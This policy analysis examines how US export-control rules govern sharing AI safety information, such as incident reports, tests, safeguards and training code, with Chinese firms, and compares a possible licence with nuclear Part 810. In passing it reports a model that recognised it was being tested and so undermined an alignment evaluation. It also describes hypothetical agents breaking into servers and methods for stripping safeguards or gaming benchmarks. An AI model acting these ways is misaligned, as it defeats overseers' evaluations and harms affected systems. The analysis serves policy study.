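The table applies these rules to information a US company might send to China. It assumes that the ordinary firm has no known military or intelligence role and the listed firm's entry covers all items under the EAR.

| Information | Ordinary Chinese firm | Firm on the Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Published test method | No licence | No licence |
| Unpublished incident report | Usually no licence | Licence needed |
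| Unpublished safety training code | Usually no licence | Licence needed |
| Closed model weights, as a copy for testing | No general requirement, but BIS can impose one | Licence needed |
| Closed model, through remote access for testing | Probably no licence, but BIS can try to impose one | Unclear |

A researcher might publish a test method, such as a set of questions that checks whether a model will help someone make a pathogen. The researcher can then send it to any Chinese firm without a licence. If a listed firm asks why its results look odd, an answer that draws on unpublished work may need a licence. The researcher can avoid this by publishing the answer first, which is easy when the details are harmless.

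Publication works less well for incident reports. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into the servers of a Chinese cloud provider. The company can usually email an ordinary provider a report describing the flaw the agent used, the commands it ran and how engineers stopped it, without needing a licence. The EAR control some technology for hacking tools, but they exempt information needed to fix a vulnerability or respond to an incident.

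Current law most clearly hinders safety when the provider is on the Entity List. The American company then generally needs a licence to send it the unpublished details, even though the provider is the victim and may be the only Chinese party that can fix the flaw. Publishing the report would remove the licence requirement but would also reveal the flaw to other attackers before the provider had fixed it.

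Some safety training code that teaches a model to decline dangerous requests could also make the model more useful in general. A nuclear official would want to know how much, but under BIS rules the answer does not affect whether the code needs a licence. The code is not on the control list, so an ordinary Chinese firm can receive it without a licence, though sending it to a listed firm requires one.

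A Chinese laboratory that wants to test a closed model could receive a copy of the weights or use the model remotely. Since November no entry on the control list has covered the weights, but few companies would hand over a copy, because the recipient could run the model without paying and remove its safeguards. Remote access gives the laboratory much less. Under the older BIS opinions it is not an export, so even a listed firm could have it. The reasoning of the June letter would make remote access an export, and a cautious company would ask BIS before giving a listed firm an account.

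Testers do not face this problem with open models. The weights are public, and a listed firm can download them like anyone else.

### What a nuclear-style licence would have to forbid

Part 810's shorter route for operational safety helps a reactor consultancy because the consultancy would otherwise have to submit a full application to the Secretary of Energy. If BIS created a similar route for AI incident reports, an ordinary Chinese firm would gain nothing, because it can already receive them without a licence. The route would help such a firm only if the government first restricted the reports.

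Requiring a licence would work against the goal of encouraging sharing, because companies that can now send an email would have to apply and wait for an answer. For nuclear technology going to China, that wait has averaged more than a year. A faster licensing system is possible, but it would still be slower than requiring no licence.

The best argument for a new restriction is that it would also cover knowledge that makes AI more capable. A US company can now give an ordinary Chinese developer an unpublished method for training models more cheaply, unless some specific control applies. Someone who finds this too permissive might support a general control on AI know-how, with an easier route for safety information. But that control would exist to protect the American lead in AI, and the easier route would only limit the damage to safety cooperation.

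This possibility is less remote than it was before June. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could define the technical features of worrying models and publish a control on them. A control without an exemption for safety testing would create the same problem that the operational safety route in Part 810 addresses.

The restriction already exists for firms on the Entity List, so the nuclear precedent is directly useful there. BIS could state a presumption of approval for narrow categories, such as warnings about a flaw in the recipient's own system, without restricting anyone else. For firms not on the list, a written BIS opinion that safety information needs no licence would probably help more than a licence. Many companies have no export lawyer who can confidently tell them they are free to share, and the June letter gave the rest a reason to hesitate.

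### The US–China AI channel

On September 25, 2026, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House said that the US and Chinese governments had established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. China's State Council confirmed this the next day in almost the same words.

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which differ in two details. The Americans called the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text uses "AI". The Americans also promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text uses "in November 2026".

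The announcement named the channel but did not specify when it would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026)). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis* (2026)).

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes experts on how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected one trigger to be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other online systems in either country. He thought both governments would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic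 harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

A channel of this kind could avoid part of the licensing problem, because a US company that reports an incident to a US agency is not exporting anything, and the agency can then decide what to tell Beijing. The NRC's projects with China avoided Part 810 in a similar way, but they included long training, while the AI channel is only for incidents. The channel would not carry test methods or training code unless the separate dialogue led to something more practical. It also does not change what a company may send directly to a listed firm.

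Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can currently support. The chip rule is some evidence for this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on the incident channel in talks before the summit. In November the Commerce Department issued the rule, which set new limits on Chinese access to computing power. The department said the limits were "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)). The two policies are compatible, and Washington also combined nuclear safety work with new export limits in 2018.

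By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the November exchange had taken place or that the incident channel had opened.

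## Can AI safety knowledge be separated from AI capability?

Some AI safety knowledge can be separated from capability. An American developer can warn a Chinese one about a security flaw without teaching it to build a stronger model. But a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. A licence for AI safety information would work only if officials could tell such cases apart, as the Energy Department tries to do for reactors.

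### The conditions that helped with reactors

The Energy Department can license nuclear safety exchange more easily than a regulator could license AI safety exchange, because reactor safety standards already exist, the plant is a known object, and officials most fear a physical material that inspectors can count. AI has some standards, but a model is not a fixed object and there is no material to count.

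An AI company could cite a risk management framework the way a reactor company cites a safety standard. RAND mentions an American framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and a Chinese one from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. But the American framework describes how an organization should manage risk and sets no limit that a model must meet.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a shared research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of leading American and Chinese developers. It still lists agreed risk thresholds as something researchers need to develop, and it describes AI auditing as an immature field. It describes the science of preventing AI-generated sexual images of children as more mature, with the main obstacle being getting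 companies to adopt the same standards.

Unlike advice on an existing reactor, a training method for one AI model usually works on others, including models the sender doesn't know about. The closest AI equivalent to such advice is probably a fix for a specific flaw in one model. Even a single model can behave differently depending on the tools, memory and settings its users give it. It may also detect that it is being tested. When Apollo Research, an outside testing group, evaluated Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's outputs so often identified the situation as a test that Apollo did not consider the results reliable evidence of alignment.

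Computing power is the nearest thing AI has to a countable material. Officials can count chips and estimate how many operations a training run uses, and these numbers track capability closely. But a more efficient training method raises capability without adding chips, so an inspector who counted only chips would miss the kind of gain that a licence for knowledge is supposed to control.

### What do safety scores measure?

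Officials could try to measure capability with test scores instead. If a safety method raised a model's safety score and left its capability scores unchanged, it would be a good candidate for sharing. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) examined whether safety scores change independently of capability scores.

The researchers took the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general capability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and logic. They put the results on a common scale and used principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, and each model's result on it became its capability score. They then measured the correlation between the models' ranking on this score and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means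 the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Moral knowledge (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
| Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards (three sets of attacks) | −0.28 to −0.43 |
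| Not simply agreeing with the user (Sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (WMDP) | −0.81 to −0.88 |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability at 0.8 measures little that a capability test does not. About half the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. Where the correlation was negative, more capable models did worse. For example, they contained more information that could help an attacker and were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

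Whether a safety measure looks separate from capability can depend on the metric. Ren and colleagues used two metrics to test how well models' confidence matches their accuracy. One had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy, while the other, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96. Suppose model A answers 70% of questions correctly and always reports 70% confidence, while model B answers 90% correctly and always reports 80% confidence. Model A's confidence matches its accuracy exactly, but model B gets the better Brier score. For a model that always reports the same confidence, the score is its accuracy times its error rate, plus the squared gap between its confidence and accuracy, and lower is better. Model A scores 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and model B scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1² = 0.10. Model B therefore looks safer, mainly because it answers more questions correctly.

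Newer benchmarks have similar problems. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with a general knowledge test when they counted correct decisions on both safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when they counted correct decisions on the safe records alone. On R-Judge's official score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models tested.

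The tests also gave conflicting results about which models were safe. Of the 18 models that took three of the tests, the small Llama-3.1-8B ranked safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but last at recognizing safe records as safe on R-Judge. AgentHarm's score does not distinguish refusing a task from failing at it, so a weak model may look safe partly because it is incompetent. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per test and describe their analysis as exploratory.

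Safety looks easier to separate from capability when it concerns what a model tends to do rather than what it knows. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tested how inclined models were to act dangerously, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability with LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes. Ren and colleagues had examined an earlier version of this ranking as an alignment benchmark and concluded that it largely measured capability.

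These correlations compare different models, so an official can't use them to determine what a particular method would do. A more useful experiment would be to train two copies of one model, only one of them with the new method, and compare their safety and capability. Ren and colleagues note that researchers have often stopped holding the model constant, but a licensing office could require applicants to do so. The office would also have to choose the benchmarks itself, since applicants would have an incentive to pick ones that made their methods appear to improve safety without improving capability.

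Even a perfect experiment would miss some risks, because the recipient could still learn how to get around the safeguards on American models from a method that leaves every score unchanged.

### Which areas do experts think rivals could share?

Bucknall and 21 colleagues judged how far cooperation in four areas risked advancing AI generally, helping a rival in particular, exposing sensitive information, or giving a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

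| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps a rival in particular | Exposes sensitive information | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Methods for verifying claims about AI | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Tests of AI systems | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
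| Shared software and computing power | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

They rated no risk above moderate, and concluded that protocols and verification were the easiest areas for rivals to work on together. The researchers relied on expert judgment and did not try to weigh the risks against the benefits. They also left out interpretability and did not rate training methods, the areas where safety and capability are probably hardest to separate. Their ratings therefore cover areas where the two are probably easier to separate.

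Casper and colleagues also say that competitors lose little by sharing some safety research. But they cite Bucknall's paper for this, and Sören Mindermann is an author of both documents, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

### What each kind of safety work gives away

How much a recipient gains depends on the level of detail as well as the subject. For each kind of safety work, the table lists a version that should be easier to share and one that reveals more.

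| Kind of work | Easier to share | Gives away more |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | What went wrong and who is at risk | The attack itself, or how engineers made the system work better |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Risk thresholds and overall results | Test tasks, and ways to bring out a model's full ability |
| Safeguards against misuse | The general design | Exact filters and known ways around them |
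| Training models to follow instructions | Published methods | Unpublished improvements |
| Interpretability | A check for one known fault | Findings that suggest more efficient designs |
| Verification methods | A check of one agreed claim | Details of chips, data centers and their security |

#### Incident reports

The recipient of an incident report usually learns little from it about building a stronger model. The sender mainly risks revealing a weakness in its own system. Bucknall and colleagues point out that public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so companies' private records could add a lot.

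The United States could learn from these exchanges too. According to RAND, in January 2025 all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while the US government was still discussing the idea.

A failure report can give away more if it also explains the repair, as Loral and Hughes did when they helped Chinese engineers understand rocket failures. Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's files because it loses track of its instructions during a long task. Reporting the failure would warn others, but also explaining how engineers improved the agent's memory could help the recipient sell a better agent. Casper and colleagues describe doubts about reliability and security as leading obstacles to the adoption of AI agents, so such a repair would have commercial value.

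#### Dangerous-capability tests

Some parts of a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack are safer to share than others. The threshold at which developers should worry is fairly safe to share, but the tasks are more sensitive. If a computer can score the answers automatically, a developer can have its model attempt the tasks thousands of times and train it on the successful attempts. RAND warns that a rival could use a cyber test this way to build the capability the test was meant to detect.

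Testers also need to get a model's best performance, or they may underestimate the danger. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. Developers later built the instruction into some products. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 document, likewise treats some dangerous-capability testing as suitable for rivals to share, but warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive.

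Tests for biological or nuclear risks can also contain specialist knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. One way to protect that knowledge is to test a Chinese model inside a secure computing environment that hides the questions from the model's developer. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations that such environments can keep test data private. The developer would learn whether its model had a problem but would know less about how to fix it.

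Some AI tools cannot be divided even in this way. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that a system that finds software flaws helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. The outcome then depends on whether the defenders can act first.

#### Safeguards against misuse

Safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering out harmful answers, and removing dangerous material from training data. The correlations in the table of safety scores suggest that more capable models are not automatically more resistant to misuse. A Chinese developer could therefore benefit from American help with safeguards without necessarily gaining a more capable model.

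Sharing safety tools could expose the sender's own defenses. If American and Chinese models used the same filter, anyone who studied one could look for ways around both. In June 2026, the US government restricted two Anthropic models over this kind of weakness. A filter that identifies weapons-related text for deletion could also be used to collect it.

The sender benefits unusually directly from sharing safety knowledge when a Chinese developer plans to release a model's weights, because anyone in the world can then download the model and try to remove its safeguards. Casper and colleagues consider careful filtering of the training data the hardest safeguard to remove. Good advice before the release could protect Americans from misuse that nobody could stop later.

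#### Training models to follow instructions

Safety and capability overlap most in training methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that get higher ratings. Raters can reward honesty and caution, but they also reward skill. RAND adds that a Chinese developer could use the method to make a model follow Communist Party ideology.

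Researchers published the basic method years ago, so a licence could now affect only unpublished improvements, where safety is hardest to separate from capability. A reactor consultancy can split its contract so that its safety study excludes advice on raising output, which the Energy Department refuses to count as safety. An AI developer often cannot make a similar split, because a single round of training makes the model both safer and more useful.

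Matt Sheehan suggests sharing methods that improve safety much more than capability, which would help with some of these cases. But if a model was already close to being useful for cyberattacks, a small gain in capability could matter more than a large gain in safety. Officials would have to consider both the size of the capability gain and what the recipient could do with it.

#### Interpretability

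Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, for example to find out whether it has a hidden goal. RAND reports that a few of their discoveries have inspired more efficient model designs. These designs made models cheaper to run but no safer. Such efficiency gains would particularly help Chinese developers who cannot buy enough advanced chips.

RAND does not say how large the gains were, and there is little other evidence. Ren and colleagues left the subject out because it had no well-established benchmarks. Licensing officers would find the risk hard to judge in advance, because a finding may look harmless when researchers share it and lead to a better design a year later. Sharing a tool that checks for one known fault would probably be less risky than sharing a general theory of how models work.

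#### Methods for verifying agreements

Verification methods let one party check another's claims about its AI systems. Suppose two countries agreed to limit the number of operations used to train any one model. An ideal method would confirm that a training run had stayed below the limit and reveal nothing else about the model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution.

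Such methods do little to improve a model, but developing them can expose secrets. An inspector who counts chips in a data center may also see how its owners protect it. A partner could also hide a flaw in the tools that would let it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Unlike the other kinds of safety work, verification is of little use to a country that does not share it. China would have no reason to trust an American measuring device that it could not examine. But most verification methods are still at an early stage, so there is not yet much to share.

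### Can safety help make a rival more dangerous?

Supporters of sharing argue that it serves the sender's own interest. Casper and colleagues compare AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but cooperate on safety information and standards. They also argue that a serious accident anywhere could make the public afraid of the whole technology, which would harm every developer.

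The aircraft comparison is convincing for companies but less so for governments. Boeing and Airbus mainly serve allied countries, and neither has to worry that the other's safer aircraft will be used against it. The US government, however, has to worry about how China's military would use more reliable AI.

RAND objects that safety knowledge may lead a Chinese organization to trust its AI more and use it in more places, including weapons. A similar worry was one reason US officials refused to share locks for nuclear weapons with Pakistan.

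Safety help can increase the total number of accidents if it leads the recipient to use the technology much more. Suppose 100 Chinese power companies each use an AI agent that has a 1% chance per year of causing a serious blackout, for an average of one blackout a year. American advice then cuts the chance to 0.2%. That would mean an average of one blackout every five years among the same 100 companies, but two a year if the agent's better record raised the number of users to 1,000. In this example, the advice reduces blackouts only if the number of users grows less than fivefold.

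Safety help is most valuable when the recipient would use the system widely even without it. It is riskier when doubts about safety are the main thing holding the recipient back. Competitive pressure often leads companies to use AI widely despite such doubts, but armed forces may be more cautious about weapons they cannot trust.

RAND also considers the argument that capable Chinese researchers will soon discover most American methods themselves. It accepts that there is some truth in this but replies that even a few months' lead could matter if progress speeds up. The same reasoning supports sharing safety methods quickly, because a delay of a few months would then leave more powerful systems running without them.

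### What can anyone check after a transfer?

According to New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy*, US nuclear cooperation agreements require the partner to accept IAEA safeguards, physically protect nuclear material, and ask for US consent before passing on material or equipment. If the partner breaks these terms, the United States can at least identify the fuel and the reactor, which stays where it was built.

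An AI method can be a text file that the recipient can copy in seconds. The sender can refuse further help, but it cannot take back what it has already sent, and nobody can prove later that every copy is gone.

Nuclear safety cooperation and AI safety exchange differ less than they first appear to, because reactor advice is also information, and IAEA inspectors cannot trace where it goes. Even the most sensitive nuclear knowledge may be hard to protect. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* raises doubts about whether GE Hitachi could keep the classified details of a laser method for enriching uranium secret for decades.

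The larger difference is what the recipient needs to misuse the knowledge. To turn reactor knowledge into a bomb, a country needs a reactor, a plant to extract the plutonium, and usually years of work, which gives other governments a chance to notice. A developer that already has enough chips could start using a new training method the same day, with no visible change outside the building. Export controls on chips limit the developer's computing power, but they do not reveal which methods it uses.

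Better verification tools could help a little. Bucknall and colleagues describe early methods for checking whether a developer trained a particular model on particular data. A Chinese developer could use such a method to support a claim about a model it had declared. It would be much harder to prove that it had not used an American technique in an undeclared model.

The sender keeps more control if it provides a service instead of handing over its tools. An American company could test a Chinese model on its own computers and send back the results, much as a reactor consultancy can run an analysis without sharing its source code. The American company could stop at any time. The Chinese developer would have to trust the company with its model and return for another test after every major change.

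### Who bears the harm of an accident?

Most of the harm from an accident at a Chinese reactor would probably fall on people in China. Radioactive material can cross borders, as it did after Chernobyl, but distance would considerably protect the United States. American help with Chinese reactor safety has therefore mainly protected Chinese people, along with the reputations of nuclear power and American suppliers.

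Distance offers less protection from AI than from reactor accidents. An agent running in Shanghai could break into the computers of a hospital in Ohio as easily as those of a hospital in Beijing. Casper and colleagues argue more generally that misuse or a malfunction in one place can cause harm anywhere. The United States therefore has a stronger selfish reason to help China with some kinds of AI safety than it ever had with reactor safety.

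Some AI accidents in China would do no harm outside the country. If a Chinese chatbot gives a patient in Chengdu bad medical advice, the harm stays in China, as it would after a small leak at a nuclear power station. The United States has the strongest interest in preventing accidents with systems that can act across the internet or that anyone can download. However, useful help with these systems may involve cyber tests or unpublished safeguards, which are among the riskier things to share.

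How far harm spreads also affects how careful a developer is likely to be. A Chinese reactor operator that neglects safety endangers its own staff, its neighbors and an expensive plant. An AI developer may suffer much less if its model harms strangers abroad, particularly if it has released the weights and cannot easily trace who used them. Such a developer has less reason to seek or pay for safety advice, so a licence that only allowed Americans to offer help might attract few requests from the developers whose systems most endanger the United States.

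## What would an AI safety licence on the nuclear model contain?

Nobody appears to have published a draft licence for sharing AI safety information with China, so the one here is hypothetical. For each part of the nuclear system, it includes the closest AI equivalent. The five requests used to test it later are also invented.

None of the following recent proposals appears to include a licence for safety help. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular contact between technical experts in the two governments, separate from any talks on export controls. MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* would begin with an exchange of methods for assessing and reducing AI risks, without expecting an agreement. Two AI oversight bills in Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled, according to Lee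 and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would make companies verify that AI chips stay in authorized places (Wired-Gov, *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, 2026).

Part 810 combines a general ban with quicker ways to get permission. AI has no such ban, and a US company can already send most safety information to an ordinary Chinese firm without a licence. The draft licence therefore assumes that BIS restricts unpublished know-how about the most capable AI models. Without that restriction, it would matter only for firms on the Entity List and for any model that BIS controls by letter.

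### The parts of the licence

Most of the nuclear parts come from Part 810 in the Code of Federal Regulations. The end-user check comes from the 2018 policy on China, and the reports to Congress come from the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2016.

| Part | Nuclear source | AI equivalent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Atomic Energy Act, section 57b(2) | BIS rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | BIS has no general control on AI know-how |
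| Definition | "Operational safety", tied to national or international standards | Help that lets a named AI system meet a cited safety standard | Few AI standards set a limit that a model must meet |
| Exempt information | Public information and fundamental research | The same | Some useful details are too dangerous to publish |
| Emergency route | Written notice, then 48 hours for officials to object | Immediate warning, with notice to BIS within 48 hours | The two governments have not defined an incident |
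| Routine safety help | Written approval within 45 days, for existing safeguarded reactors | Decision within 45 days, for models already trained | The help may work equally well on other models |
| Case-by-case review | Ten factors and a non-inimicality finding | Review by several agencies, counting the harm that the help could prevent | No reliable measure of benefit or capability gain |
| End-user checks | Search for adverse information about the recipient | The same, including ownership and military links | A recipient with a clean record can pass on a copy |
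| Chinese assurances | Promises of peaceful use and no onward transfer without consent | Promises about results that outsiders can test | No AI inspectors, and no obvious agency to sign |
| Conditions on reuse | Terms in the approval letter | Use only on the named system, and no training on test questions | Misuse inside a company is almost invisible |
| Reports to Congress | 14 days' notice before an approval for China, and a report every 90 days | Quarterly reports, with no advance notice in emergencies | Reports could reveal flaws that nobody has repaired |
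| Revocation | The Energy Department can revoke, suspend or modify an authorization | BIS can stop further help | Nobody can recall a file |

BIS could probably create the underlying restriction without a new law. The 2018 act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and the June 2026 letter to Anthropic relied partly on that power, according to the law firm Mayer Brown. It is harder to say what the restriction would apply to. The act defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the June letter did not identify an item for which Anthropic's models were necessary.

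BIS would therefore have to list a class of models before it could control the know-how for developing them. A company could then argue that a safety test is not necessary for developing a model, since a careless developer could build the model without it. If BIS accepted this argument, companies could share some safety information without special authorisation.

The draft changes the nuclear emergency route because an AI agent can copy a database in minutes, so 48 hours is too long to wait. The company could send its warning at once and tell BIS afterwards, provided the warning contained only what the recipient needs to stop the harm.

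Under the draft, routine help is approved if BIS does not respond within 45 days. The Energy Department refused to adopt such a rule because the Atomic Energy Act requires the Secretary to make a finding, but that act does not bind BIS. The draft also keeps the limit to existing systems, so a company could advise on a model that a Chinese developer has already trained but not on the design of the next one. As with reactors, this excludes some help at the design stage, when acting on it would cost the least.

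The Code of Federal Regulations' *Grant of specific authorization* lists ten nuclear factors, two of which would work well for AI. These are how much the help would add to what the country can already do and whether comparable help is available elsewhere. Several of the others, such as membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, have no AI equivalent.

The same list includes adherence to international safety conventions, but only for the most sensitive technology, such as enrichment. For ordinary reactor help, officials can consider the consequences of an accident under a final catch-all factor, but they don't have to. The draft would require them to, and an official who refused a request would have to estimate what harm might reach the United States if the recipient went without the help.

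### Who could judge whether the help improves safety?

The Energy Department can turn to its national laboratories for the technical analysis that the 2018 policy requires. BIS would have to find someone to do the equivalent analysis for AI.

The obvious candidate is the Commerce Department's own testing center, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is poorly equipped for the job. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The report put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, while Lee and Hedlin put it at $15 million. On either budget, the center would struggle to test the leading American models, let alone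 assess help for Chinese ones.

The center's independence is also in doubt. In October the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. The move could bring the center more money and attention. But companies would find it harder to trust the center's technical judgment on a request involving China if the same officials were also advising on a trade dispute.

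BIS could instead require an independent laboratory's opinion. Exporters of Nvidia's H200 chips to China already need a review by an independent US testing laboratory, according to JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. But a laboratory can measure the speed of a chip much more easily than the benefit of a safety method, and a laboratory that applicants choose and pay has a reason to please them.

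The Energy Department's laboratories are probably the best choice to handle requests related to weapons, because they have staff with security clearances and long experience reviewing nuclear exports. CAISI could handle the others if it had more staff and a published method.

Even a well-funded reviewer would find small effects hard to measure. Suppose an applicant says that its training method cuts successful attacks on a model from 20% to 8%, and the reviewer wants to know whether it also raises capability. The reviewer trains copies of the model with and without the method. The copies with the method average one point higher on a capability test, but scores vary between copies with a standard deviation of two points. With *n* copies of each version, the standard error of the difference is 2 × √(2/*n*). For a one-point gain to equal two standard errors, *n* must be 32. The reviewer would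 have to train 64 models to be reasonably sure of a gain that small, which few offices could afford for a large model. (These figures are invented.)

Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that older tests of AI agents check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and miss serious mistakes along the way. A reviewer using such a test could conclude that a good safety method had no benefit, because the agent booked the right flight with or without it.

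### Which standards could anchor the definition?

A workable definition of AI safety assistance might be "help that makes an identified AI system better able to meet a published standard for preventing unauthorized access to computers, loss of human control, or assistance with weapons of mass destruction". The wording follows Part 810, which lists the harms a safety standard must address and requires the applicant to cite the standard.

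Listing the harms is easier than specifying a standard. Without a cited standard, an AI company could label too many improvements as safety work, as some nuclear companies did, because almost any improvement makes a model slightly less likely to do something harmful.

Existing American frameworks mostly describe how a company should manage risk, so they would rarely determine whether a particular method qualifies. China's rules may be more useful. According to Lee and Hedlin, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online services, recently required controls on model behavior, safety testing, and protection against security flaws and loss of control. Part 810 probably accepts the host country's standards. An AI licence could do the same, in which case the American company would be helping a Chinese developer comply with Chinese rules.

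China's AI rules also restrict political speech. If BIS accepted every Chinese standard, a company could describe help with censorship as help with compliance, so BIS would have to name each acceptable provision.

A standard written jointly by the two countries would avoid that problem. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026, from the Russian state outlet Sputnik). If the exchange produced an agreed test with a pass mark, applicants could cite it.

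Companies can already work on such standards without a licence. In July 2024 BIS exempted certain technology and software from the EAR when companies release it to help write a standard that they intend to publish, according to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department, BIS Issues New Rule To Help Safeguard U.S. Role* (2024). The exemption began with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms firm, which BIS put on the Entity List in 2019 before finding that American companies needed to work with it on 5G standards. Wiley's *Commerce Department Removes Key Export Control Barriers for U.S. Industry Participants* traces the early steps. A later rule let companies release low-level technology for this purpose to every firm on the list (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Relaxed to Aid Participation in Standards-Related Activities*).

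This exemption may be a better precedent for AI than Part 810. It belongs to the regulations that cover AI, and it applies to listed firms. BIS also accepted that some contact with a blacklisted company served American interests. The exemption does not cover private advice to one developer, but it could help produce the standards that a licence for such advice would need.

### What could Beijing promise that anyone could check?

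The promises of peaceful use and no onward transfer in the nuclear model would work poorly for AI, because nobody outside a Chinese company could see which of its teams had read an American document.

In November President Trump and President Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The understanding may help to set expectations, but it has the same weakness, because a foreign government cannot tell from outside whether a person or a program chose a target.

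It is also unclear who would sign for China. Lee and Hedlin point out that the country has no specialized body like CAISSI and that several ministries and agencies share oversight of AI. The Cyberspace Administration could sign for the companies it regulates, but it does not control the armed forces, whose use of AI worries American officials most.

Checkable promises would be about what the recipient will do with the help. For example, a developer could promise to install a safeguard before it releases a model. If the developer publishes the weights, an American laboratory can download the model and test it. If the model is closed, outsiders can at least test it through the public service. These checks show whether the United States got the safety benefit for which it granted the licence, but not whether the recipient also used the help elsewhere.

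A promise not to train on test questions is also partly checkable. Suppose an American company has 400 questions of similar difficulty and gives a Chinese developer 200 chosen at random. The developer's next model answers 90% of the shared questions correctly but only 60% of those the company held back. The standard error of that gap is about four points, so a 30-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. A developer could make cheating harder to detect by training on rewritten or similar questions, which would raise both scores.

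American applicants could also certify some facts themselves. To export H200 chips to China, for instance, a company must certify that the sale will not materially delay orders from US customers (Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026)). A safety company could certify what a file contains and how it tested the file. Officials should not ask it to certify what the recipient will do later, because it could not do so.

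The draft would ask Beijing for assurances only in case-by-case reviews, as Part 810 does. If the two governments agreed on standard wording in advance, they could avoid much of the delay that assurances caused in nuclear cases.

### Would source code and listed firms be shut out?

In 2018 the U.S. Department of Energy refused all exports of source code. Applying the same rule to AI safety would exclude far more work than it did in the nuclear case, because an AI test or safeguard often consists of code, while a consultant can explain a reactor risk in a written report.

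The refusal would also make recipients less willing to use American tools. A Chinese engineer who receives a security program from an American rival and cannot read its code has good reason to suspect a backdoor. A compiled version was a reasonable compromise for reactor programs, but many Chinese companies would reject a compiled program that needed access to their most valuable models.

The draft divides code by what it does. Code that repairs a flaw or runs a test could use the 45-day route. Training code would go to case-by-case review, because the recipient could apply it to any model. Officials would refuse code from the systems that build and run an American company's leading models.

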